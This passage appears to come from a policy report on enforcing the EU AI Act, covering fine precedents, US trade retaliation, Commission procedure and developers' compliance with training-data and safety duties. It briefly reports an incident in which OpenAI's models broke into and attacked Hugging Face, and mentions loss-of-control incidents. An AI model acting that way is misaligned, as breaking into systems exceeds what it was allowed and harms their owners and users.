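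European businesses could provide an important part of that revenue. A bank that buys access to a model will want technical documentation and some assurance that the service will still exist next year. An unresolved breach of the AI Act would give the bank a reason to choose another supplier. Prighter evidently thinks compliance helps win customers, since its service comes with a badge for the client's website. If Moonshot earned €40 million a year from European businesses and lost half of it after an adverse decision, the €20 million lost in the first year would exceed the maximum fine of €15 million.

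This argument is stronger for companies that sell hosted services than for those that mainly give models away. A European bank can run K3 on its own servers or rent it from another cloud company, and Moonshot may then earn nothing that a sanction could take away. Some customers may not know whose model they are using, and those who don't will not ask the developer about the AI Act. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies unwittingly relying on Chinese AI inside open-source software.

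Gao told Yicai's readers in August that the AI Office could fine foreign providers and have their models taken down, so Chinese businesspeople have at least heard of the threat. But Moonshot faces a more immediate threat from Washington. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reported that in July 2026 the US Commerce Department was investigating the company's use of American chips and the Treasury Secretary was threatening sanctions. Moonshot needs advanced chips to train its next model, whereas many of the European customers it could lose are only potential customers.

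## Political backing and American retaliation

The Commission has fined American technology companies repeatedly since 2025, despite American threats to retaliate. But it has been slow, and most of the fines were far below the legal maximum. If these cases are a guide, an AI developer could expect a fairly small fine about two years after proceedings open.

### Fines under the two digital laws

The table covers the main decisions against American companies under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The shares of the legal maximum are estimates based on each company's worldwide revenue in the year before the decision.

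| Company and law | Opened | Decided | Fine | Share of maximum | What the company changed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (DMA) | 25 March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million | 1.4% | Let app developers link to outside offers, with new fees | Filed July 2025 |
| Meta (DMA) | 25 March 2024 | April 2025 | €200 million | 1.3% | Promised a choice of ads using less personal data from January 2026 | Announced |
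| X (DSA) | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | About 80%, if only X's own revenue counts | Had 60 working days to propose a fix for its paid checkmarks | Filed February 2026 |
| Google (DMA, two decisions) | 25 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | €460 million and €430 million | 1.3% and 1.2% | New terms for app developers, and tests of new search pages | Possible until early October 2026 |

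Apple restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta made users either pay or accept personalised advertising. Google favoured its own services in search results and restricted developers in much the same way as Apple. The Commission found X's blue checkmark misleading because users could take it as proof of who was behind an account (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

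The four DMA fines all fall between 1.2 and 1.4 per cent of the maximum. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) mentions the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breaches but no fixed percentage. The similarity may therefore be a coincidence, but a company estimating its own risk would still notice it.

X's fine looks very different because X is much smaller. If its revenue was about €2.5 billion, the maximum fine under the DSA was €150 million. The true share may be lower, since the Commission may have counted more than X's revenue. According to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*, X.AI Holdings and Musk separately challenged the same decision in court, which suggests that they also dispute who is liable.

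The Commission had fined only three companies under the DSA by July 2026, and the other two were Chinese-owned. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May and AliExpress €550 million in July (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). These two fines make up 86 per cent of the total under the DSA. Each was about 7 per cent of the maximum, if the maximum is based on the parent company's turnover. That is roughly five times the share that Apple, Meta and Google were fined under the DMA. The laws and the breaches differ, but these figures do not fit the American complaint that the EU singles out American companies.

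### What an AI developer could expect

The Commission took 13 months to reach decisions on Apple and Meta, nearly 24 on X and 28 on Google. It took 19 months on Temu, according to the dates in The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*, and 28 on AliExpress. The median is between 21 and 22 months. At that pace, if the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in January 2027, any fine would come in late 2028.

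This is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out unfinished cases. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* describes how the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach even a preliminary finding on its addictive design. The Commission also missed the DMA's 12-month target for decisions in all three cases, and Chapter V of the AI Act has no such target.

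Appeals take even longer. The Commission fined Google over its Android operating system in 2018, and the EU's highest court confirmed a €4.1 billion penalty only in 2026.

The next table applies these shares to the AI Act's maximum fine, with the same assumed turnovers as before.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €360 million | €120 million |
| Fine at the DMA share (1.3%) | €4.7 million | €1.6 million |
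| Fine at the Temu and AliExpress share (7%) | €25 million | €8.4 million |

Temu and AliExpress are a closer comparison, because the Commission fined them for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Article 55 requires AI developers to do both. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Commission regards this failure as a particularly serious breach but reduced AliExpress's fine because the DSA was new. The first AI developer to face a fine could ask for a reduction for the same reason.

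A fine of €25 million is less than one day of OpenAI's assumed turnover, and a quarter of what a month's delay to a model would cost it in the earlier example. The first fine could be larger if the Commission treats a loss-of-control incident as more serious than unsafe toys. A small company's fine could also be near the maximum, as X's was if only X's own revenue counts.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

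The nearest precedent against a model developer comes from Italy's Garante, which used the GDPR against OpenAI and later against DeepSeek. On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for opting out of the use of personal data in training.

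The fine took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about this, failed to report a data breach and lacked proper age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

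The restriction led to product changes within a month, while the fine came after 21 months and was overturned in court. This suggests that, under the AI Act, developers have more reason to fear market restrictions than fines. But the Garante could act quickly because it used an emergency power and demanded changes that a few engineers could make. Better safeguards against a model's dangerous capabilities would take longer to build and check.

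A Rome court's judgment does not bind the EU courts, which would hear any challenge to a Commission fine. The Commission also has far more experience of such litigation than the Garante, though it sometimes loses. The General Court annulled fines of more than €900 million each on Intel and Qualcomm in 2022, and a €1.49 billion fine on Google in 2024. In the Google case, it agreed with most of the Commission's findings but decided the Commission had not considered all the relevant circumstances. A first case about whether a developer tested its model adequately could easily fail for the same reason.

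### American threats and what came of them

In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. The usual legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign practice and impose tariffs or other restrictions if it finds the practice unreasonable or discriminatory.

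| Date | Threat or measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Trump threatens a Section 301 investigation over Google's €2.95 billion antitrust fine | American lawmakers were still asking for an investigation of EU digital rules in July 2026 |
| November 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offers relief on steel tariffs if the EU reconsiders its digital rules | The steel and aluminium tariffs were still in place in April 2026 |
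| 16 December 2025 | USTR threatens fees or restrictions on European service companies | No Section 301 case on the DMA had begun by June 2026 |
| 23 December 2025 | The State Department bars a former EU commissioner and four campaigners from the United States | Took effect |
| June 2026 | Trump threatens 100 per cent tariffs on EU countries planning digital services taxes | Aimed at national taxes, not EU rules |
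| 24 July 2026 | Trump announces a Section 301 investigation and a "substantial" tariff over Google's DMA fine | USTR had not completed the formal steps by 27 July |

Fortnam (2025), in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*, reported the September threat within a day or so of the fine. The December threat followed the fine on X. According to TechInformed, USTR named European companies that operate in the American market, including Siemens, SAP, Spotify and Mistral. The threat to Mistral matters for the AI Act because an American restriction could hurt Europe's main model developer in retaliation for a fine on an American developer.

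The visa bans were unusual because they affected individuals, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the drafting of the DSA. His successors must now consider that a decision against an American company could keep them out of the United States after they leave office.

Within hours of Google's DMA fine, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that recent DMA measures amounted to "de facto forced technology transfer" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). He was referring partly to the Commission's orders of 16 July, which require Google to share search data with competitors. A demand for a developer's model weights would invite a stronger version of the same accusation, because the weights are the company's most valuable asset.

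Trump went further the next day, predicting that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026). But he needed a legal procedure to impose the tariff he threatened. USTR would normally have to publish a notice, define the scope, take comments and hold hearings (TrendForce, 2026). Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* notes that a new investigation would take months, though Trump could revive his first-term investigation into European digital taxes. It adds that he has carried out some tariff threats against large trading partners and dropped others.

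American courts are another obstacle to retaliation. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest tariffs in February 2026, and two small businesses sued over the tariffs that replaced them on the day he threatened the EU. A European commissioner could reasonably think retaliation was possible but neither immediate nor certain.

### Whether the pressure changed decisions

Several press reports suggest that concern about American retaliation has influenced the Commission's enforcement against technology companies. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission planned minimal fines for Apple and Meta to avoid a confrontation with Trump. In July it reported that the Commission had delayed its decision on X during the trade negotiations. In September Reuters reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up a €2.95 billion fine against Google. The Commission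 adopted the fine a few days later. The Google case is the clearest of these because the report identified who objected and why.

The three DMA cases that opened on the same day allow a rough test of whether American pressure delays decisions. Google waited 15 months longer than Apple for a decision. About nine of those months passed before the Commission issued its preliminary findings against Google in March 2025, mostly before Trump took office. The other six came after the findings, when American threats were a constant concern. Pressure could explain those six months, but so could the "extensive dialogue" with Google that the Commission mentions, during which the company began to change its services.

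It is harder to tell whether the pressure made the fines smaller. They were small shares of the maximum, but the Commission was applying a new law, and there is no DMA fine from before 2025 to compare them with. Google's antitrust fine of September 2025 was a much larger share, about 9 per cent of the maximum, although Trump was threatening the EU then too. The Commission may have been more confident in fining Google because it had decades of antitrust case law behind it. If so, the first fines under the AI Act would be small even without American pressure, because that law is also new.

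There is better evidence that pressure has not stopped decisions altogether. The Commission adopted the July 2026 fine on Google while Washington was preparing new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, spoke of a duty to defend the rule of law (The Irish Times, *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats*, 2026). However, if the Commission decided not to open a case because of a trade dispute, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

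Giving way might not bring the EU much relief either. On the day of the Google fine, the Trump administration announced tariffs on some 60 trading partners, including the EU, saying they did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. The investigation behind them had begun in March, when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote that officials had "all but admitted" to using such investigations to rebuild the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down. A threat of tariffs works only if the other side can avoid them by complying, and the EU would have faced these tariffs even if it had never fined Google.

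### A dialogue about the rules

The Commission has made one concession, agreeing to talk to Washington about how it applies its digital laws. In December 2025 Šefčovič told Bloomberg that the EU would protect its "tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg Government, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*, 2025). By April 2026 he had agreed to a "digital dialogue" but still refused to abolish any rules (Corlin and Tadeo, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, 2026). Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) describes the EU's position as refusing to negotiate the laws themselves but involving the American government in their implementation.

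Such talks could be useful. For example, American officials could point out that a demand conflicts with American export controls before a developer has to choose which government to disobey. But an AI developer facing a case might also hope that Washington would use the talks to postpone it. Greer evidently wants DMA enforcement postponed, since he said after the Google fine that real dialogue could "only take place during a ceasefire". If the Commission accepted that condition, it would have to suspend enforcement during the talks, and Washington would have little reason to finish them.

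The Commission issued the July orders and the July fine after agreeing to the dialogue, so it had not agreed to pause enforcement by then. It has not yet faced the same choice over the AI Act. Most American complaints concern the DMA, the DSA and digital taxes, and no fine under the AI Act has yet given Washington a reason to add the Act to those complaints.

### Who must agree to a fine

Virkkunen's department would draft a decision to fine an AI developer. The Commission's Legal Service and other interested departments, surely including the trade department if the developer is American, would then give their opinions. After that, the commissioners' political advisers would try to settle any disagreement.

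The commissioners can adopt a decision in writing if none of them objects by a deadline. If one objects, they discuss it at a meeting. They usually seek consensus, but the EU treaties require only a majority, so 14 of the 27 could approve a fine. Šefčovič could therefore delay a fine but not veto it. Von der Leyen has more influence because she sets the agenda and can hold a case back without a vote. Member states' governments have no vote on a fine under Article 101.

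The trade department has a strong argument. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An additional tariff of one percentage point on all of them would cost about €5.3 billion a year, nearly 15 times OpenAI's assumed maximum fine, although American importers would bear part of the cost. Even a 5 per cent chance of an AI Act fine causing such a tariff for a year would have an expected cost of €265 million.

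These costs would fall on carmakers, drug companies and wine producers that have nothing to do with AI. They know what a tariff would cost them and can complain to their commissioner immediately. Far more people would benefit from safer models, but they cannot tell which accident a fine prevented. A fair comparison would also include the fine's main benefit, which is deterring breaches by other developers rather than raising revenue. Nobody in the Commission can estimate that deterrent effect with much confidence.

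The EU could deter retaliation with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It lets the EU restrict imports, services, investment and access to public contracts if a foreign government uses economic pressure to change the EU's policies. At least 15 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, must first agree that coercion has occurred. The EU did not use the law during the tariff dispute of 2025, so the American government has some reason to doubt that it would do so to defend a fine on OpenAI.

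### Proposals for an independent enforcer

Concern that politics might influence the Commission's cases is much older than the AI Act. In the 1990s Germany argued for an independent European cartel office, modelled on its own. In its June 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, although mainly to coordinate national authorities. The final law did not adopt this proposal.

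An independent agency could not drop a fine in exchange for lower steel tariffs, because it would have no part in trade negotiations. American officials would have less reason to threaten it, and a developer could not hope for the trade commissioner to intervene on its behalf. The agency could also set its own pay scales and hiring rules, which would help with the shortage of technical staff.

Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU courts have not let the EU institutions delegate broad political discretion to other bodies, including agencies. But the European Securities and Markets Authority already fines credit rating agencies under detailed rules, so an EU agency with clearly defined powers over AI models should be possible. Deciding whether to withdraw a model that thousands of companies use would involve much more discretion, so the Commission might have to keep that power.

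An independent agency would still face some political influence. Governments would negotiate its budget and have a say in who led it, and Washington could still retaliate against the EU as a whole. The agency would also need new legislation and then time to recruit, so it could not handle the first cases. A smaller reform would give the Commission a deadline for deciding AI Act cases. Such a target is easy to miss, as the DMA shows, but it would make delays visible.

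### The Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the member states

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 is mixed evidence of the EU's determination. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, under pressure from European industry and the American government, and it postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. But the Commission did not propose postponing its own powers over general-purpose models, and the final law gave the AI Office additional powers over products such as ChatGPT.

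This is better evidence that the Commission wanted to keep the option of fining developers than that it intends to fine anyone. Leaving a power in the law causes few problems with Washington until someone uses it. Sparing the model rules also put little burden on European industry, since far more European companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules.

Parliament has been the most consistent supporter of enforcement. Its members have pressed for more staff at the AI Office and for access to Mythos, and Parliament has used its say over the trade deal with the United States to attach conditions. According to Steptoe, the later, softer version of these conditions would end the deal in December 2029 and suspend it if the United States did not carry out its side by the end of 2026. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, but it cannot order a fine, and its members disagree about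 how much regulation Europe needs.

The larger member states are more cautious about the AI Act. In November 2025 France and Germany jointly called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. They did not ask for the same delay to the rules for general-purpose models, and neither government has an obvious interest in protecting OpenAI. But Germany exports many cars to the United States, and France would worry about any precedent that could be used against Mistral. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause to the Act earlier that year.

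Ireland has the most to lose, because it hosts the European offices of most of the American developers and exports large amounts of medicine to the United States. Yet its ambassador in Washington, Geraldine Byrne Nason, defended the Google fine, saying "We do not discriminate", while hoping for talks about Trump's threat, according to Transport Topics. If the Irish government is willing to defend a fine publicly, most other member governments probably won't openly oppose one.

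### Dependence on American models and cloud services

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. Many European companies and governments therefore rely on American companies for both the model and the computers it runs on. A fine would not interrupt these services, but it could start a dispute in which Washington interrupts them. Many people would have thought that far-fetched before June 2026, when the American government cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks.

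The American order complicates the Commission's position but also strengthens the case for acting. A European government that fears another cut-off will want alternatives to American models, and will worry less about offending a supplier it already plans to depend on less. The Commission is preparing laws on "tech sovereignty", which Steptoe expects to cause further trouble in the trade negotiations. But good alternatives will take years, and the first AI Act cases will come before they are ready.

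American companies also differ in their interests. Under the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), rival AI services must get the same access to Android phone features that Gemini has. OpenAI and Anthropic could gain European users from this order, which Greer has attacked. They would probably prefer Washington to oppose the AI Act and leave this part of the DMA alone, which makes it harder for the American government to speak for the whole industry.

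Those who want retaliation do not make that distinction. ITIF, a Washington think tank that often defends large technology companies, concluded in *The EU’s Latest Google Fine Confirms the DMA Was Built to Target* (2026) that the DMA is an "extractive mechanism". Fines of little more than 1 per cent of the maximum are hard to reconcile with this view, because a government that mainly wanted money could have demanded much more. ITIF's argument about the choice of targets is stronger, since five of the seven companies under the DMA's main rules are American.

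### After the American midterms

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump and a backlash against technology companies would help. Von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but said it would take time. Virkkunen was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

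The election does not remove the tariff threat. Congress gave the president his powers under Section 301 decades ago, and the Democrats would need his signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, to take them back. They will control the committees from January 2027, and they can make retaliation more awkward by holding hearings and refusing to support it. Jim Jordan, a Republican, will lose the chairmanship of the House Judiciary Committee. The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) names him among the critics of the EU's digital laws. But Democrats have also complained about the DMA, and those from California have many technology workers among their voters.

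The Commission might hesitate to fine a company like OpenAI while asking Washington to join a global agreement, just as it hesitated over X during the trade talks. But American negotiators would have less reason to offer anything if they believed the EU would never use its existing powers.

American regulation of frontier developers could ease EU enforcement more than the election does. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, American lawmakers proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk, Soares reports. If American law required the same test records and incident reports as the AI Act, developers could prepare them once for both governments. American officials would also find it harder to call EU requests for those records discriminatory.

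Even a stricter American government might object to a European fine. It could argue that it already supervises these companies and that a second penalty for the same incident is unfair, or that a model's weights are too sensitive to share with Brussels. The June order against Anthropic rested on national security, and an administration that regards frontier models as a security matter may be less willing to let a foreign regulator examine them. The AI Office would then have the best chance of political support if Americans were also victims, as they were when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

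## How the companies have behaved under the threat

The best way to see whether the threat of a fine matters to the companies is to compare their conduct before and after 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. The clearest change is in the public summaries of training data that developers must publish. Most large developers published none for nearly a year after this requirement began, then published many within weeks of 2 August 2026.

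### Who signed the Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Euronews counted 26 companies among the first signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. The small company Accexible, for example, was on the list in April but not in September. None of the large developers left, although a signatory can withdraw at any time.

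OpenAI called the Code a workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. In a Reuters report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry. Neither company mentioned fines, but companies rarely admit publicly that they fear a regulator.

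xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. The safety chapter involves the most technical work, so this may look like an odd choice. But xAI already had a safety framework, whereas promises about copyright and training data could help people who sue it.

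Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, even though it faces one of the largest potential fines. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews reported. Meta's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.3 billion. At that rate, a fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $6.8 billion.

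A year later Meta signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, but stayed out of the general-purpose Code. PPC Land (2026) reported the decision on 28 July, five days before the labelling duties became binding. The labelling code requires watermarks and a free tool for detecting AI-generated content, so complying takes real engineering work. Meta said it had been working on labelling since February 2024, and warned that a growing number of labels would confuse people.

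### What signing is worth

The European Commission promised signatories increased trust. It also said that if they did not fully implement the Code immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them. Non-signatories may face more questions and more demands for access to their models, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's point by point. A company that rejects one chapter loses the benefits of signing for the duties in that chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected smaller fines.

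Signing is therefore weak evidence that a company fears the AI Office. It brings some benefits, requires little at first and is easy to reverse. Meta's refusal is more informative, because Meta apparently decided that extra questions would be less of a burden than the commitments.

The benefits of signing have been hard to see so far. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies that the Commission has confirmed questioning about the summer's incidents, both signed the whole Code. Requests are normally confidential, so Meta, which did not sign, may be facing closer supervision than is publicly known.

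### Summaries of training data

The training summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check, because it has to be public. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* noted that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models had all come out without a meaningful summary. The documents OpenAI and Google released with their models described the training data only very briefly. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* likewise found that leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions.

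Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents they could find that month. They turned the template into 242 questions, weighted by importance, and gave each answer a full, half or zero mark. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it, for example to enforce a copyright.

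| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft did not label its document as the legally required summary, and the researchers were unsure whether it was meant to be one. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

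Google and OpenAI said in January that they were still working out what the rules required. Much smaller developers scored well, which weakens that excuse, though some of these developers also had less to disclose. Bria, for example, trained its model only on licensed images.

#### The rush before the deadline

The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later, more than seven months after that model came out. After fines became possible, OpenAI was punctual, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release.

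Other developers published around this time. On 7 August AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab is at Trinity College Dublin, and two of the study's three authors work there. By early December the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The share of models with a summary hardly changed, from 66 per cent in August to 63 per cent in December, but the lab was examining more models by then.

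The next table compares the lab's December grades, which run from A+ to F, with each company's position on the Code.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Anthropic | Yes | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | Yes | C+ | C | 14 |
| Microsoft | Yes | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | Yes | C | C | 2 |
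| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | C to C+ | C | None listed |
| Meta | No | C | D+ | None listed |

Meta and xAI did about as well as the companies that signed the whole Code. On this duty, the Code seems to matter less than the law behind it, which applies to all of them. All 46 models without a summary come from signatories, but that is probably because the lab checked signatories first. Its list leaves out Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, although the lab found no summary from Moonshot in August.

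The gaps suggest that companies prioritized their newest products. Anthropic has published summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models but not for six earlier ones, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a version of Luna, it may not need its own summary.

Several Chinese developers also responded. In August the lab found a summary from only one, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Companies may therefore prefer to comply when a duty is easy to meet, even if the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from them.

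#### What the summaries leave out

The template has a field for the websites that a provider's crawlers collected data from, but the lab reported in August that no provider had named them. Most providers also said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition. A newspaper therefore cannot check whether its articles were in the training data. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" filter illegal content in a particular way.

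A list of crawled websites costs little to compile, but publishing it could be expensive because it would help others sue. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The companies have therefore done the inexpensive part of the duty and avoided the part that could expose them to similar cases. Their behavior is consistent with expecting the AI Office to notice a missing document but not to dispute its contents.

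Some of the vagueness is the Commission's fault, because its template has only three size bands for text (Maynard, *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*). Gemini 3 Pro falls in the same band as a Hugging Face model with three billion parameters, because both used more than 10 trillion tokens. But Google also answered only three of the template's six questions about types of data source, which is harder to blame on the template.

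The grades are not legal findings either. The researchers treat optional questions as compulsory to reward openness, so a company could get a C and still meet the legal minimum. In the original study, one researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, which is less reliable than two people scoring independently.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

The most detailed assessment of the companies' safety commitments predates enforcement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published policies of 12 developers for SaferAI, the non-profit that later campaigned for early enforcement. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.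 The median was 18 per cent.

The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company keeps 18 per cent of its promises under the Code. But some of the gaps would also matter under the Code, which calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk and decide in advance which they would accept. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. The Code also requires signatories to deal with loss of control, but most companies described research plans for this instead of safeguards.

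Many of the policies leave the company free to decide later. Most say that it "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. Under several, companies judge risk by comparison with competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk officer or involving auditors requires no scientific breakthrough, so governance should be among the first things to improve if the companies now take the AI Office more seriously. Repeating the study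 with the same criteria would show whether governance has improved.

Published policies also reveal little about what happens inside a company. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each model with systemic risk, but they need not publish it in full. Outsiders therefore mostly cannot compare these reports with the Code's commitments, although the AI Office can.

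### Delayed releases, lobbying and other costly responses

A delayed product is better evidence that a company fears the law than a published document is, if the law caused the delay. Meta launched its Muse agent, which carries out tasks for users, in September 2026. It reached Britain only in November (ICO, *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). On 30 November the European Commission said Meta had informed it of the coming EU release (Κωστάκη, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026).

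Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act is unlikely to explain the first two months of Europe's wait. At most, it explains the additional delay after the British launch, which data protection law or the Digital Services Act could also explain. To launch in Britain, Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme with the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, so its refusal to sign the Code does not come from a general unwillingness to make promises to regulators.

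Meta also has to decide whether to publish the weights of its most capable model, Muse Wonder, which it released in October. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, writes that this decision will determine Meta's obligations under the AI Act. That is true only if the model poses no systemic risk, because models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, publishing its weights would probably not reduce the company's paperwork much.

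OpenAI's summaries name its Irish subsidiary as the provider, so it needs no authorised representative. This gives the Commission a company it can easily pursue, but it could also help OpenAI argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts towards the maximum fine. The subsidiary already existed, so naming it took OpenAI almost no effort.

Lobbying suggests that companies expect the rules to affect them, because they would have little reason to fight rules they thought nobody would enforce. The Decoder reports that Mistral joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay. Mistral also signed the Code. Google signed the labelling code while warning that more complex regulation could harm Europe's competitiveness. But companies also lobby to protect their customers and prevent stricter laws later, and much of the European campaign concerned the rules for high-risk systems.

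Securities filings are weaker evidence because listed companies mention almost every regulatory risk, partly to protect themselves if investors sue. New compliance staff would be stronger evidence, but companies do not normally report how many people they employ to comply with a particular law.

### Other reasons to comply

American state laws could explain much of what the companies do about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used internally. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027. If the frameworks improve next year, it will be hard to tell which government's rules caused the improvement. All 12 companies in the study had published their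 frameworks before either law took effect, following an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

The training summaries are more useful for telling these explanations apart. A separate California law has required developers to describe their training data since January 2026, but OpenAI's European summaries came in late July. Business customers would want such information when they choose a model, not seven months after its release. Companies that hoped to improve their reputation would presumably make the summaries easy to find, yet the lab found some of them almost by accident, and OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page.

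Google's existing practice better explains its decision to sign the labelling code. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) presents the signature as a continuation of the company's work on SynthID, its watermarking technology. Google already marks its images, so it gives up little by promising to do so.

The timing of the summaries still does not prove that the companies feared a fine, because a company that was simply working to deadlines would also have published in late July. The Commission had promised patience during the first year, so a law-abiding company could have treated August 2026 as the real deadline. Mätzler, who represents providers, describes supervision before that date as "very cooperative".

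The missing lists of websites are a better test because no company wants to give copyright lawyers such a list, and customers have little use for it. If the AI Office insisted on the lists and the companies then published them, fear of a sanction would be the most likely reason. If the summaries stay as vague as they are now, the companies have probably concluded that the AI Office will not insist on the lists.

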